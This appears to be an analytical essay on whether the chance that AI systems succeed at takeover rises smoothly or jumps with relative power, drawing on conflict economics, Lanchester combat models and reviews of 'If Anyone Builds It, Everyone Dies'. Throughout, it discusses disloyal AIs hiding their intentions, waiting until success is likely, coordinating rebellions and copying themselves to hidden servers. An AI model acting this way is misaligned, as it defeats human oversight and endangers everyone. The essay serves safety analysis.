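# Contest success functions and whether the odds of AI takeover rise smoothly with relative power

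## Takeover, relative power and the shape of the odds

In AI safety research, takeover means an outcome in which one or more AI systems end human control against the wishes of the people who built and run them. A takeover attempt is an act aimed at that outcome, whether or not it succeeds. Much of the disagreement about the danger is about how the odds of success change as AI systems gain power relative to humans. The odds could rise gradually, so that attempts by weak systems usually fail but occasionally succeed, or they could jump at some level of power, below which attempts fail and above which they succeed.

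Economists who study conflict use a standard tool called the contest success function, which gives each side's probability of winning based on the power or effort both sides commit. That probability can rise smoothly with relative power, as in a football league. A better team wins more than half the time and a much better team wins most of the time, but the bottom club still occasionally beats the champions. The probability can also jump at a threshold, as in a sealed-bid auction, where the highest bidder always wins, even if the margin is only a pound.

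For AI takeover the quantity that matters is the power ratio, written r: the AI side's power divided by the power opposing it. "Power" here bundles together whatever helps a side to win, such as computing hardware, money, weapons, skill at planning and hacking, and the cooperation of others. The transition width measures how steep the curve is. It is the factor by which r must grow for the chance of winning to go from 10% to 90%. With a width of 2, one doubling of relative power turns a long shot into a strong favourite. With a width of 50, the attacker could become ten times stronger from the same starting point and still face a real chance of losing. A threshold is the limiting case, in which the chance of winning jumps from near 0 to near 1 at one power ratio. (Some contest success functions use the gap between the two sides' power instead of the ratio. In the ratio version an exponent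 called decisiveness sets how much a small lead decides the outcome.)

The shape of the odds affects how much operators can learn from testing. If there is a threshold, an AI system below it would gain nothing by turning on its operators. A loyal system and a disloyal but sensible one would therefore behave alike, and the operators could learn very little from good conduct about which of the two they have. The first system above the threshold is the first that would gain from disloyalty, and if it is disloyal, nobody will be able to repeat the test.

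If the odds of takeover rise smoothly with relative power, they don't jump at a single moment. One system might have a 5% chance of winning, its successor 15%, and the one after that 40%, and some disloyal systems may try and fail. The danger also starts earlier, because even weaker systems have some chance of winning. Ten independent attempts at 5% each give about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds, if people learn nothing from the failures.

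### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) about superintelligence, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Their argument depends on a sharp line between two stages. Before the line, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist having its goals changed. After it, an AI would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Engineers can test their methods of alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend) only before the line, but those methods have to work after it on the first attempt.

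Yudkowsky had earlier called this the "first critical try", in a passage that Carlsmith quotes in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). In that passage, Yudkowsky granted that people can solve very hard problems when they get many attempts. He guessed that with unlimited retries, humanity would work out within a hundred years which alignment ideas were sound. He thought the problem was lethal because a failure past the line leaves nobody to try again.

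In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they think tests below the line are weak evidence of behaviour above it. Suppose a country is considering making a man named Bob its dictator, and first tests him as mock dictator of his town. His good behaviour there proves little, because the townspeople are watching and can still remove him, and he can't use the army to pressure parliament.

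They also consider some possible fixes and see problems with each. Engineers could trick a weaker AI into believing that it has a chance to seize power, and train it to decline. But an AI that falls for a fake weapon differs from one that has built a real weapon and understands it in detail. Engineers could instead try to read the AI's internal states and predict what it would do with a real opportunity. That prediction would rest on a theory of machine cognition that no one has tested on an AI able to seize power, and the AI's mind would probably change a good deal before it gained that ability. Having several superintelligences police one another has the same problem, since people would get only one attempt at making it work.

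Most of this argument concerns the AI's options, and it would still have some force if the odds of takeover rose smoothly with relative power. A system with a 60% chance of winning has an option that a system with a 1% chance lacks, and may behave differently as a result. The threshold adds the claim that there are no systems with intermediate odds to observe.

Carlsmith thinks people infer too much from the phrase "first critical try". Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to the assumption that nobody has poisoned it, but no one worries, because the assumption is almost certainly true. People also get some hard things right the first time, such as landing on the moon, by working in lower-stakes settings that resemble the real one closely enough to learn from. So the worry about AI depends heavily on a separate claim, that no such settings exist for alignment,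 and Carlsmith does not try to settle whether that claim is true.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith ties the first critical try to the moment when AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which one system or a group of them would succeed in taking over if they tried. He distinguishes four types of this advantage, based on how many agents have to act and how closely together.

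| Type | What it means | Can people avoid it? | What disaster then requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AI agents | Yes, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough relative to each agent | That one agent tries |
| Coordination | A set of agents would succeed together, and they are able to coordinate | Harder; people could rely less on AI agents to restrain other AI agents, and could block coordination between them | All of them try, in concert |
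| Short-term correlation | If a set of agents all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating, nearly all humans would lose power | Harder still, because blocking coordination is not enough | All of them choose to seek power within that period |
| Long-term correlation | The same, over a long period | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to notice and correct each case | All of them choose to seek power at some point in the longer period |

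Measures that keep the world in the hopeful first row can also push it toward the second. To stop a superintelligent hacker, people may need a superintelligent defender, and to supervise an AI whose work they cannot follow, they may need another AI. Each arrangement denies one agent a unilateral advantage by giving power to others, and all the agents together may then be strong enough to win if they coordinate. Carlsmith sees some ways to avoid this: AI tools that are not agents, technology whose properties humans can verify, and fields where defence is easier than attack. But he thinks some set of agents will probably have a coordination advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

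AI agents could also act at the same time without any plan. A war or natural disaster might improve the prospects of many agents at once. This would be a common shock, a chance event that helps or harms all units of one side together. One agent's visible rebellion might also draw in others who hope for a share of the spoils. This resembles an allegiance cascade among humans, in which people or institutions change sides because others have.

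Carlsmith's types show how much r depends on who counts as the AI side, though he does not use a power ratio himself. If ten AI agents have one unit of power each and humans have five, a lone rebel faces nine loyal agents plus the humans, so r is 1/14, or about 0.07. If all ten rebel together, r is 10/5, or 2, which is 28 times higher even though no system has become more capable. Even a fairly gentle success curve could then produce a sudden change in the odds.

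In a footnote, Carlsmith also drops the idea that an AI either can or cannot take over. A given attempt succeeds with some probability, so there may be no point at which a system "gets" a decisive strategic advantage, only a succession of systems that are each more likely to win than the last. He does not say how steeply the odds would rise.

### Capability, success and attempts

Several reviewers of the 2025 book rejected its sharp divide between before and after, but they were not all talking about the same thing. AI capability may grow smoothly over time, the chance that a takeover succeeds may rise smoothly with the power ratio, and the number of takeover attempts may rise smoothly as success becomes more likely. Any one of these can be true while the others are false.

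Most of the reviews concern capability over time. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to the book's "binary" viewpoint. He expects no single moment of transition, because progress so far has been continuous, though exponential, and different skills pass the human level at different times. He also points out that humans with AI assistance grow stronger as AI does. The book claims that humanity gets one shot. Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (2025) that this claim depends on a fast takeoff, a rapid and sharp rise from subhuman to superhuman ability, and that the book hardly defends that assumption. In her view, if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, people get more than one shot. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal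 of her review, she withdrew some of her wording but maintained that the book's scenario needs a radical discontinuity between the first AI of general human-level ability and the systems before it.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, likewise finds no explanation of why there should be a "clean break" between AIs weak enough to study and the first one past the point of no return. He guesses that the supposed break is something like the leap from chimpanzee to human intelligence. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris focuses instead on the period before superintelligence. Quite powerful AI may be around for some time by then, and researchers will have had far more practice with AIs that misbehave in noticeable ways. He thinks this period offers many opportunities to reduce the risk, and he finds almost nothing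 in the book about why they would not help.

A reply under Barak's review, evidently by Yudkowsky, holds that all this misses the point. It argues that people can learn from their failures only on one side of the gap, because on the other side failure kills them, and that crossing the gap continuously does not remove the need to generalise across it. This seems right as far as it goes. Barak answers that the generalisation happens in many small steps, from each generation of models to the next, with no single "Game Day". The philosopher William MacAskill makes a similar point in a comment under *A Reply to MacAskill on “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. If the claim is that present safety work is insufficient rather than irrelevant, he does not see how anyone can be so confident of it.

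The size of the steps depends partly on the success curve. Suppose, for illustration, that the power ratio doubles every six months. With a transition width of 2, AI systems go from a 10% chance of winning to a 90% chance in half a year, perhaps within one generation of models. With a width of 64, the same change takes three years, even though capability grows just as smoothly in both cases. The power ratio also may not rise as fast as capability. If the defenders' power grows as fast as the attackers', r stays constant.

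Only one of these reviewers directly disputes the success curve. In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* (2025), a writer who signs as "dvd" and has a background in social science and national security asks why there shouldn't be a period when an AI might be able to kill everyone but might also lose. Combatants with vast advantages sometimes lose wars through bad luck or surprise. An AI of roughly human ability but with superhuman hacking skills might set off a nuclear war by faking a missile attack on radar screens, or the trick might fail.

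Yudkowsky and Soares give a partial answer in *Will there be warning shots?*, another page of their supplement, where they remark that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. That may well be true of the damage, but such an AI might still have some small chance of destroying the whole planet. They compare the fight against a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, a comparison Kraus quotes. When power is that lopsided, the stronger side's chance of winning is near 1 whether the odds rise smoothly or jump at a threshold. The two models differ when neither side is hopelessly outmatched, and the cavalry comparison does not cover that case.

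The likelihood of an attempt follows yet another curve, because an AI that could win may prefer to wait. Its attempt threshold, written p*, is the chance of success above which it would rather try than wait or stay loyal. If p* is 95%, people may see no attempts while the true odds climb from 1% to 90%, and then face one that will probably work. Commenters under the semi-outsider review replied to dvd that an AI in the in-between period would usually do better to wait, and would know it. He answered that people often start wars too early, and that an AI facing retraining might not be able to wait. If some AIs did act early, a failed attempt could serve as a warning shot, meaning a failed or limited harmful act that shows the danger while people can still correct it.

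Barak doubts that a model would care only about takeover, identify with its successors and lie low for several generations until one of them could win. He expects any tendency to act covertly to change gradually from model to model and to become visible well before superintelligence. As a counterexample, a commenter on his review supposed that disloyal AIs above capability level X could reliably hide their intentions, while takeover became possible only at a much higher level Y. Researchers could then study disloyal systems only below X, and would have to trust that their methods still worked up to Y. The systems they caught might also be unrepresentative, since they would be the ones that were bad at hiding.

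## Ratio and difference functions in conflict economics

Economists mostly use two formulas for the success curve. The ratio form depends on the ratio of the two sides' power, and the difference form depends on the gap in power. Either formula can give a gentle slope or something very close to a threshold, depending on one parameter. Their predictions differ most for very weak attackers and when both sides grow.

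Jack Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989) compared ratio and difference functions. Earlier work had mostly dealt with rent-seeking, in which firms or lobbies spend money to win a favour from government. Hirshleifer pointed out that the same mathematics applies to battles, elections, strikes, lawsuits and rivalry between siblings. In each case two sides commit resources C1 and C2, and a formula turns these into p, side 1's chance of winning. He also let p stand for side 1's share of a prize that the two sides divide, and some of his arguments work better when p is a share.

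### The ratio form

The ratio form comes from Gordon Tullock's work on rent-seeking. Side 1's odds of winning (its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing) equal C1/C2 raised to the power m. If r is the power ratio C1/C2, this gives

p = r^m / (1 + r^m)

The exponent m is the contest's decisiveness. Hirshleifer first called it the "mass effect parameter" and later, in *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000), the "decisiveness parameter". Equal forces have equal chances whatever m is, but a side with twice its opponent's power wins 67% of the time if m is 1, 89% if m is 3, and 99.9% if m is 10.

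The chance of winning is 10% when r^m is 1/9 and 90% when r^m is 9. Between those points, r^m grows by a factor of 81, so r grows by a factor of 81^(1/m), which is the width of the transition.

| Decisiveness (m) | r for a 10% chance | r for a 90% chance | Transition width | Chance with half the opponent's power | Chance with a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 9 | 81 | 33% | 9% |
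| 2 | 0.33 | 3 | 9 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 2.08 | 4.3 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |

For a doubling of relative power to raise a side's chance of winning from 10% to 90%, m has to be about 6.3. For a 50-fold increase to do the same, m only has to be about 1.1.

As m grows without bound, the transition width shrinks towards 1. If r is even slightly below 1, r^m falls towards zero, and the chance of winning falls with it. If r is even slightly above 1, the chance rises towards certainty. Hirshleifer noted in a footnote that this limiting case corresponds to Lanchester's equations of combat, in which the larger force always wins after adjusting for fighting effectiveness. In *Contest functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013) describe the same limit as an all-pay auction, where every bidder pays but only the highest bidder gets the prize. People who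 disagree about whether takeover has a threshold can therefore be understood as disagreeing about the size of m.

The curve also changes shape with m. If m is 1 or less, every extra unit of power adds less to the chance of winning than the unit before it. If m is above 1, the curve is S-shaped. Extra power brings increasing returns at first, up to an inflection point at

r = ((m − 1)/(m + 1))^(1/m), where p = (m − 1)/(2m)

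and diminishing returns after that. With m at 3 the inflection comes when side 1 has 79% of its opponent's power and a one-in-three chance of winning. With m at 10 it comes at 98% of the opponent's power and a 45% chance. It always comes before the forces are equal, and Hirshleifer thought this was wrong for military conflict.

### The difference form

Hirshleifer's alternative is a logistic curve in the gap between the two sides:

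p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C1 − C2)))

The parameter k sets the steepness of the curve. The curve is S-shaped for every positive k, and its inflection point is always at equal forces, where p is 50%. He thought this fitted military experience, in which a side gains enormously by going from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger. He cited T. N. Dupuy's study of combat between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, where the curves generally had their inflection points a little away from equal forces. Dupuy attributed this to the better performance of German units.

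No adjustment to Tullock's formula would meet this objection. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, proved that no smooth function that treats the sides alike, rewards extra force and depends only on the ratio of forces can have its inflection at equal forces. But the objection depends on measuring power in ordinary units. If each step along the axis is a doubling of r, the ratio form is a logistic curve with its inflection at equal forces. Since people often describe AI progress in doublings, I don't think the location of the inflection point helps much in choosing which form to use for takeover.

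Hirshleifer also objected that, under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to an opponent who commits any amount. Under the difference form, with k at 0.04 and an opponent who commits 100 units, that side keeps 1.8%. Hirshleifer found this more realistic, because even an unresisted victor has to spend effort on finding and extracting the spoils. He expected the ratio form to fit near-ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He expected the difference form to fit better where the losing side has refuges, information is poor, or the victor gets tired and distracted.

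These are good reasons to think that a beaten side keeps part of the prize, but weaker reasons to think that it sometimes wins. An AI system that has copied itself to a server its operators don't know about has a refuge, but it has not ended human control. When applied to takeover, p is the chance of success, and a 1.8% chance for an attacker with no power is hard to believe.

### Peace, submission and insurgency

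Hirshleifer also asked how much effort each side would choose to commit. Suppose side 1 values the prize at V1 and picks its effort to maximise V1 × p − C1, while side 2 does the same with its own values. An equilibrium is a pair of efforts where neither side can gain by changing only its own.

Under the ratio form, peace is never an equilibrium. If neither side commits any effort, they split the prize, but then either side can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100% with the smallest possible effort. One-sided submission is not an equilibrium either. If side 2 gives up, side 1 wins with any positive effort, so it can always do better by cutting its effort further, and no positive amount is optimal.

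Under the difference form, the first unit of effort raises the chance of winning by only about k/4, so neither side can gain a sudden advantage from a tiny effort. Ewerhart's exact condition for peace is that neither side values the prize at more than 4/k, which is 100 when k is 0.04.

In Hirshleifer's second numerical example, one side submits. He set k at 0.04 and let side 1 value the prize at 400 and side 2 at 100. In equilibrium side 1 commits about 65.8 units and side 2 commits nothing, and the outcome is 93.3% to 6.7%. Side 1's profit is 307.4 and side 2's is 6.7. Side 2 has no reason to resist, because even at the steepest point of the curve an extra unit of effort would bring it only 100 × 0.04/4 = 1, which is what the unit costs, and everywhere else it would bring less.

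With the same prize values and the ratio form with m = 1, both sides fight. Side 1 commits 64 and side 2 commits 16. Side 1 wins 80% of the time, and side 2's expected profit is only 4. The choice of formula therefore determines whether the weaker side fights.

Hirshleifer presented peace and submission as possible under the difference form but not the ratio form. That is true of these two formulas, but others also allow peace. Levine and Mattozzi (2022), in *Success in contests*, showed that a contest with any continuous success function has a peaceful equilibrium if effort costs are high enough. Tullock's ratio formula excludes peace because it is discontinuous at zero effort.

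The difference form has no equilibrium in which each side commits a fixed amount when the stakes are too high for peace but too even for one side to submit. Hirshleifer left these cases unsolved, and Ewerhart solved them. In some, which he calls war, both sides randomise how much they commit. In others, which he calls insurgency, the stronger side commits a fixed amount, while the weaker side usually commits nothing but occasionally attacks with more force than the stronger side has committed. If the stronger side values victory more, the attacks become rarer but no smaller.

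Very steep curves push contestants further towards these extremes. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) covers contests with two or more participants and proves that, once luck matters little enough, each contestant either stays wholly passive or sometimes commits almost as much as the second-highest value that anyone places on the prize. This can happen even among identical contestants. If the odds of takeover rose sharply around a threshold, one might therefore see long quiet periods and a few all-out attempts, with little in between. But these models assume that every side knows the curve and what the others want, and that a side that fails loses only the effort it spent. An AI system that expected its operators to delete it after a failure would have more reason to wait.

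### What happens when both sides grow

If both sides become ten times stronger, r stays the same, and so do the odds under the ratio form. Under the difference form the odds change, because the gap between the sides also becomes ten times larger. Writing C for the opponent's power, the difference form becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−kC(r − 1)))

so its steepness in r is k times C. The chance of winning goes from 10% to 90% as r goes from 1 − 2.2/(kC) to 1 + 2.2/(kC). With k at 0.04 and C at 100, that range is about 0.45 to 1.55, a transition width of 3.4. With C at 1,000 it is 0.945 to 1.055, a width of only 1.12. The ratio form would need an m of about 40 to be that steep.

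Suppose an attacker has 90% of the defender's power. The difference form gives it a 40% chance of winning a fight of 90 units against 100, but only 1.8% in a fight of 900 against 1,000. The ratio form with m = 3 gives 42% in both cases.

This matters for AI because the defenders' power may grow along with the attackers'. If the difference form were right, a contest that looked smooth at a small scale would become something like a threshold at a large one, and small-scale tests would overstate the danger from weak attackers. If the ratio form were right with a constant m, small-scale results would hold at larger scales.

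The difference form is also harder to use here because its parameter k is measured per unit of power, so anyone using it has to decide what one unit of power is. The ratio form's exponent m has no unit. This makes the ratio form easier to apply to something as loosely defined as the power of an AI system, though it doesn't make it more accurate.

### Luck as the source of the curve

Both forms follow from a model of a fight in which each side's performance depends on its effort and on luck, and the side that performs better wins. Jia and colleagues describe how different kinds of luck lead to different formulas.

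The logistic difference form results if luck adds to effort and each side's luck is drawn independently from an extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random values. The ratio form results if luck multiplies effort and is drawn from a related distribution, the inverse exponential. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the two derivations are the same one on different scales.

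In the difference form, luck changes a side's effective strength by a fixed number of units, perhaps 30 soldiers, which can decide a skirmish but hardly matters between large armies. In the ratio form, luck changes it by a fixed percentage, so luck matters as much in a large war as in a small one. In both forms, each side's luck is a common shock, meaning that a single random draw affects all its forces.

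The exponent m varies inversely with the amount of luck in the contest. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference, and as m grows without bound, luck disappears. In the ratio form, one standard deviation of good luck multiplies a side's effective strength by about 3.6 if m is 1, 1.5 if m is 3, and 1.14 if m is 10. Expecting a sharp threshold for takeover therefore means believing that surprise, error and accident would rarely change either side's effective strength by much more than about a tenth.

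The kind of luck matters most for weak attackers. Suppose luck multiplies strength, but its logarithm follows a bell curve, and the transition width is 4.3, the same as for the ratio form with m at 3. The two curves are almost indistinguishable between 10% and 90%. But for an attacker with a tenth of its opponent's power, the ratio form gives about 1 chance in 1,000 and the bell-curve version about 1 in 36,000. The difference form, with k at 0.04 and an opponent of 100 units, has a slightly narrower transition and gives the same attacker 2.7%. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of almost 1,000, even though the curves look similar in the middle, so we can't use data on fairly even fights to estimate how often very weak takeover attempts would succeed.

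### What the axioms assume about a fight

One can also derive formulas from general properties that a success function ought to have, as *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas 1996) does for both forms. Some of the axioms are mild: the chances add up to 1, more effort helps, and the contestants' names don't matter. The key axiom is independence, which means that the relative chances of any two contestants depend only on their own efforts. Together, the axioms imply that each contestant's chance is some function of its effort, divided by the sum of that function over all contestants.

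One further axiom then determines the formula. If multiplying everyone's effort by the same number leaves the odds unchanged, the function is a power of effort, which gives the ratio form. If adding the same amount to everyone's effort leaves the odds unchanged, the function is an exponential, which gives the difference form. The addition axiom is odd for a fight, because it gives 1,010 soldiers against 1,000 the same odds as 10 soldiers against none, which is 60% if k is 0.04. Under the ratio form with m at 3, the army of 1,010 wins 50.7% of the time, and the 10 soldiers without an opponent are certain to win. *New contest success functions* (2014) describes a family of formulas that satisfy a mixture of the two axioms.

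Independence is a strong assumption when contestants can join forces. In the earlier example, ten AI agents have one unit of power each and humans have five. If m is 1, the chance that some AI wins is 67% whether the agents fight separately or together. If m is 3, that chance is 7.4% if every agent fights for itself and 89% if they fight as one side. The axioms don't determine whether to count the agents separately or as one side, and they leave out the possibility that agents change sides during the fight.

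Skaperdas's axioms also give no particular reason to prefer Tullock's formula for a contest between humans and a single united AI side. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, notes that the proofs need at least three contestants and that counterexamples exist for two. With two sides, many curves, including the bell-curve version above, treat the sides alike and depend only on r.

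Azrieli and Chambers (2024), in *Success functions in large contests*, reached a related result for contests with very many participants, in which everyone whose performance passes a cutoff wins. They found that a general model of noisy performance requires only fairly weak axioms, while a model in which luck is added to effort requires much stronger ones, including that the odds stay the same when everyone's effort rises by the same amount.

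Yu's own contribution concerns headstarts, which give a contestant a chance of winning before it makes any effort. With headstarts, multiplying all efforts by the same number changes the odds, because the headstarts don't grow with the efforts. Yu therefore applies the scale axiom only to the part of each contestant's influence that comes from effort. The resulting formula replaces C^m with b + a × C^m, where b is the headstart and a is how effective the effort is.

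Humans might have a headstart over AI systems, since they already hold the offices, own the hardware and control the power supply. Suppose m is 1, both sides' efforts are equally effective, and humans have a headstart of 100. An AI side that commits 50 units against 100 wins 50/250, or 20% of the time. If both efforts grow tenfold, it wins 500/1,600, or 31%, because the headstart is now a smaller share of the total. Growth in both efforts therefore helps the weaker attacker here but hurts it under the difference form. Headstarts also remove the jump at zero effort. If each side has a headstart of b and m is 1, peace is an equilibrium if neither side values the prize at more than 4b.

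Jia and colleagues describe formulas that allow for draws. In one, a side wins only if it outperforms its opponent by a sufficient margin, and its chance of winning is r^m / (r^m + c), with c above 1. If c is 2, equal forces each win a third of the time and draw a third of the time. A draw would probably leave humans in control for the moment, so it counts as a failed takeover. With m at 3, the AI side would then need 1.26 times the humans' power for an even chance of success. The transition width would still be 4.3, because allowing for draws in this way moves the curve without making it steeper.

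## Attrition models and the effect of force size

The ratio form and the difference form give different results when both sides grow, and neither is derived from the events of a fight. Attrition models start from those events, using the rate at which each side destroys the other's units to calculate which side is left at the end. The result falls between the two forms, with the curve getting steeper as forces grow, but more slowly than under the difference form. This result depends on an assumption about luck that copies of a single AI model may not satisfy.

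### The square law

In *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916), the British engineer Frederick Lanchester examined what an army gains by concentrating its forces. He argued that outnumbering the enemy two to one gains little when men fight with swords, because only about as many can fight at once as there are enemies in front of them. When they have rifles, every man can shoot at any enemy in range.

Suppose the two sides have A and B units. Each unit on the first side destroys a enemy units per hour, and each unit on the second side destroys b. The losses are then

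dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

To find the winner, multiply the first equation by aA and the second by bB. Both right-hand sides become −abAB, so the left-hand sides must be equal:

aA × dA/dt = bB × dB/dt

The left side is the rate of change of aA²/2, and the right side is the rate of change of bB²/2. These two quantities fall at the same speed, so the gap between them never changes:

aA² − bB² = constant

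*Lanchester combat models* (MacKay, 2005) shows that the sign of the constant determines the winner. If it is positive, the first side can't be wiped out while any of the enemy remain, so it wins with √(A² − (b/a)B²) units left. If the constant is negative, the second side wins.

This is the square law, under which a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because extra units add both to the damage the side deals and to what the enemy has to destroy, while better weapons add only to the damage. In MacKay's example, a force with twice as many units beats one whose units are three times as effective, because 2² is more than 3. An AI side with a tenth as many units as its human opponents would need units 100 times as effective to match them.

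Lanchester's own example shows the advantage of concentrating forces. An army of 1,000 meets an equally good army of 1,000 that has split into halves. The undivided army destroys the first 500 and has 866 men left, then destroys the second 500 and has 707 left. If the enemy had stayed together, the two armies would have been evenly matched.

These equations contain no randomness, so they give a pure threshold. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026) expresses it as a critical force size, which in the notation used here is B√(b/a). An attacker always loses below that size and always wins above it. If units are equally effective, a force of 1,000 always beats a force of 999 and has about 45 units left.

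### The linear law

In Lanchester's ancient battle, men fight in pairs, and both sides' losses come from the same set of duels. The losses then stay in a fixed proportion, and the constant is aA − bB, without the squares. Cangiotti, Capolli and Sensi (2021), in *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare*, derive the same law for unaimed fire, such as shelling an area where the enemy is hiding. A side's losses then depend on how many enemies are firing and also on how many of its own units are there to be hit:

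dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Numbers and effectiveness now count equally. A force with a tenth of the units needs only ten times the effectiveness per unit to match its opponent, and splitting an army does not weaken it. The outcome still changes at a threshold, where aA equals bB.

Which law applies can depend on how unequal the sides are. MacKay considers a small, technically superior force facing a crowd. The few find targets easily, while most of the crowd can't get a shot at them. He shows that the few can win at least the early stages if they are far ahead on the linear measure (number times effectiveness), even when they would lose under the square law. They may still lose later, once the crowd has thinned out. A takeover attempt by a few very capable systems might resemble this case more than two armies firing at each other.

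With more than two sides, the threshold also depends on who fights whom. Cangiotti and colleagues prove that in a free-for-all under the linear law, the army whose initial size multiplied by its effectiveness is highest wins, even if the others together are much stronger. In the earlier example of ten AI agents and humans with five units, humans would win a free-for-all but lose to the agents' combined army.

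### Adding chance

Lanchester knew that his law was one of averages and wouldn't hold strictly for small numbers. He also noticed that an even fight is unstable, since any advantage "will tend to augment". Kearney and Martin (2019), in *On a stochastic version of Lanchester's model of combat*, study a version with chance in it, where units fall one at a time. Under the square law, when A and B units remain, the next loss falls on

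- the first side with probability bB/(aA + bB)
- the second side with probability aA/(aA + bB)

and the battle continues until one side has nothing left. Mathematicians call the version with equally effective units the O.K. Corral model, after a gunfight in Arizona in 1881.

When two gunmen fight one, the lone gunman is hit first with probability 2/3, which ends the fight. Otherwise, the fight becomes one against one, and each side has an even chance of winning. The pair therefore wins with probability 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 83%.

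*Discrete Lanchester attrition models* (Hankin, 2024) gives exact results for every battle up to nine units against nine. A side with twice as many units as its opponent wins 83% of the time with 2 against 1, 92% with 4 against 2, 96% with 6 against 3 and 98% with 8 against 4. The power ratio is the same in all four battles, but the weaker side's chance of winning drops from 17% to 2%.

Very weak attackers do much worse than the ratio form with m = 3 predicts. A lone unit facing n opponents must win every exchange, and its chance of doing so is 1/(n + 1)!. Against ten opponents, that is about 1 in 40 million, compared with about 1 in 1,000 under the ratio form.

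For larger forces the exact formula takes a lot of computation, so Kearney and Martin use an approximation. They replace the battle with a race in which each side loses units independently. A side with x units left waits a random time before losing the next one, and the average wait is its combat strength, f(x). The other side, with y units left, waits g(y) on average. Under the square law, f(x) = ax and g(y) = by. A stronger side waits longer between losses, and the side that lasts longer wins. Because the waiting times have no memory, the next loss is as likely to fall on a given side in the race as in the battle.

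Each side's total time is a sum of many independent waits, so it roughly follows a bell curve. The averages are F for the first side and G for the second, and the variances are V_F and V_G:

F = aA²/2 and G = bB²/2

V_F = a²A³/3 and V_G = b²B³/3

The first side's chance of winning is then

p ≈ Φ(θ), where θ = (F − G) / √(V_F + V_G)

Here θ is the first side's lead measured in standard deviations of luck, and Φ(θ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below θ. F − G is half of Lanchester's constant, so the two sides have even odds exactly at his threshold.

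Kearney and Martin test the approximation on a battle of 12 against 10 with equally effective units. The larger side's exact chance of winning is 0.768, and the approximation gives 0.77. The approximation is less accurate for 12 against 8 when the smaller side's units are twice as effective, giving a figure slightly above the exact chance of 0.575.

### Why large battles are more predictable

Suppose one side has 10% more units than the other, and all units are equally effective. For 11 units against 10, F − G is 10.5 and the standard deviation is about 27.9, so θ is 0.38 and the larger side has a 65% chance of winning. If both sides have ten times as many units, F − G is 100 times as large but the standard deviation is only about 32 times as large, so θ rises to 1.19 and the larger side's chance rises to 88%. Another tenfold increase raises θ to 3.77 and the chance to 99.99%.

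The table shows these results beside the same calculation for the linear law, where f and g are constant and each loss is equally likely to fall on either side. The widths come from holding the defender's force fixed and varying the attacker's.

| Battle | Square law: chance for the larger side | Square law: transition width | Linear law: chance for the larger side | Linear law: transition width |
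|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 against 10 | 65% | 2.0 | 59% | 3.3 |
| 110 against 100 | 88% | 1.23 | 75% | 1.44 |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | 99.99% | 1.07 | 98.5% | 1.12 |

Under the square law, the chance of winning rises from 10% to 90% as r goes from about 1 − 1.05/√B to 1 + 1.05/√B, where B is the size of the defending force. The width of this range is proportional to 1/√B, so B has to be 100 times larger for the range to shrink to a tenth.

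The steepness therefore grows with the square root of force size. Under the ratio form it stays constant, and under the difference form it grows in direct proportion to size. To match the square-law widths in the table, the ratio form would need an m of about 6 for ten defenders, 21 for a hundred and 66 for a thousand. If a takeover were a battle between thousands of separate units, the people who expect a threshold would be right in practice. An attacker with 90% of the defender's units would win about 35% of the time at 9 against 10, 11% at 90 against 100, and roughly 1 time in 25,000 at 900 against 1,000.

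Most of this sharpness comes from the number of units, and fairly little comes from feedback. Under the square law, a side that gets ahead by luck also fires more than its opponent, so its lead tends to grow, while under the linear law early luck has no effect on later losses. For 110 against 100, θ is 1.19 with this feedback and 0.69 without it, a ratio of about √3. Tripling the number of units has the same effect, so a linear-law battle of 330 against 300 gives the larger side the same 88% chance of winning as a square-law battle of 110 against 100. Going from ten units to a thousand has a much larger effect, multiplying θ by 10.

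Feedback has a bigger effect on how lopsided the result is. In Lanchester's equations, two equal armies of 1,000 wipe each other out. When chance is included, the winner has about 187 survivors on average under the square law, by Kearney and Martin's formula, and about 36 under the linear law, by the same reasoning. *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) states the general theorem for the square law, that the number of survivors grows as the 3/4 power of the starting number. A lopsided victory is therefore weak evidence that the winner was much stronger to begin with.

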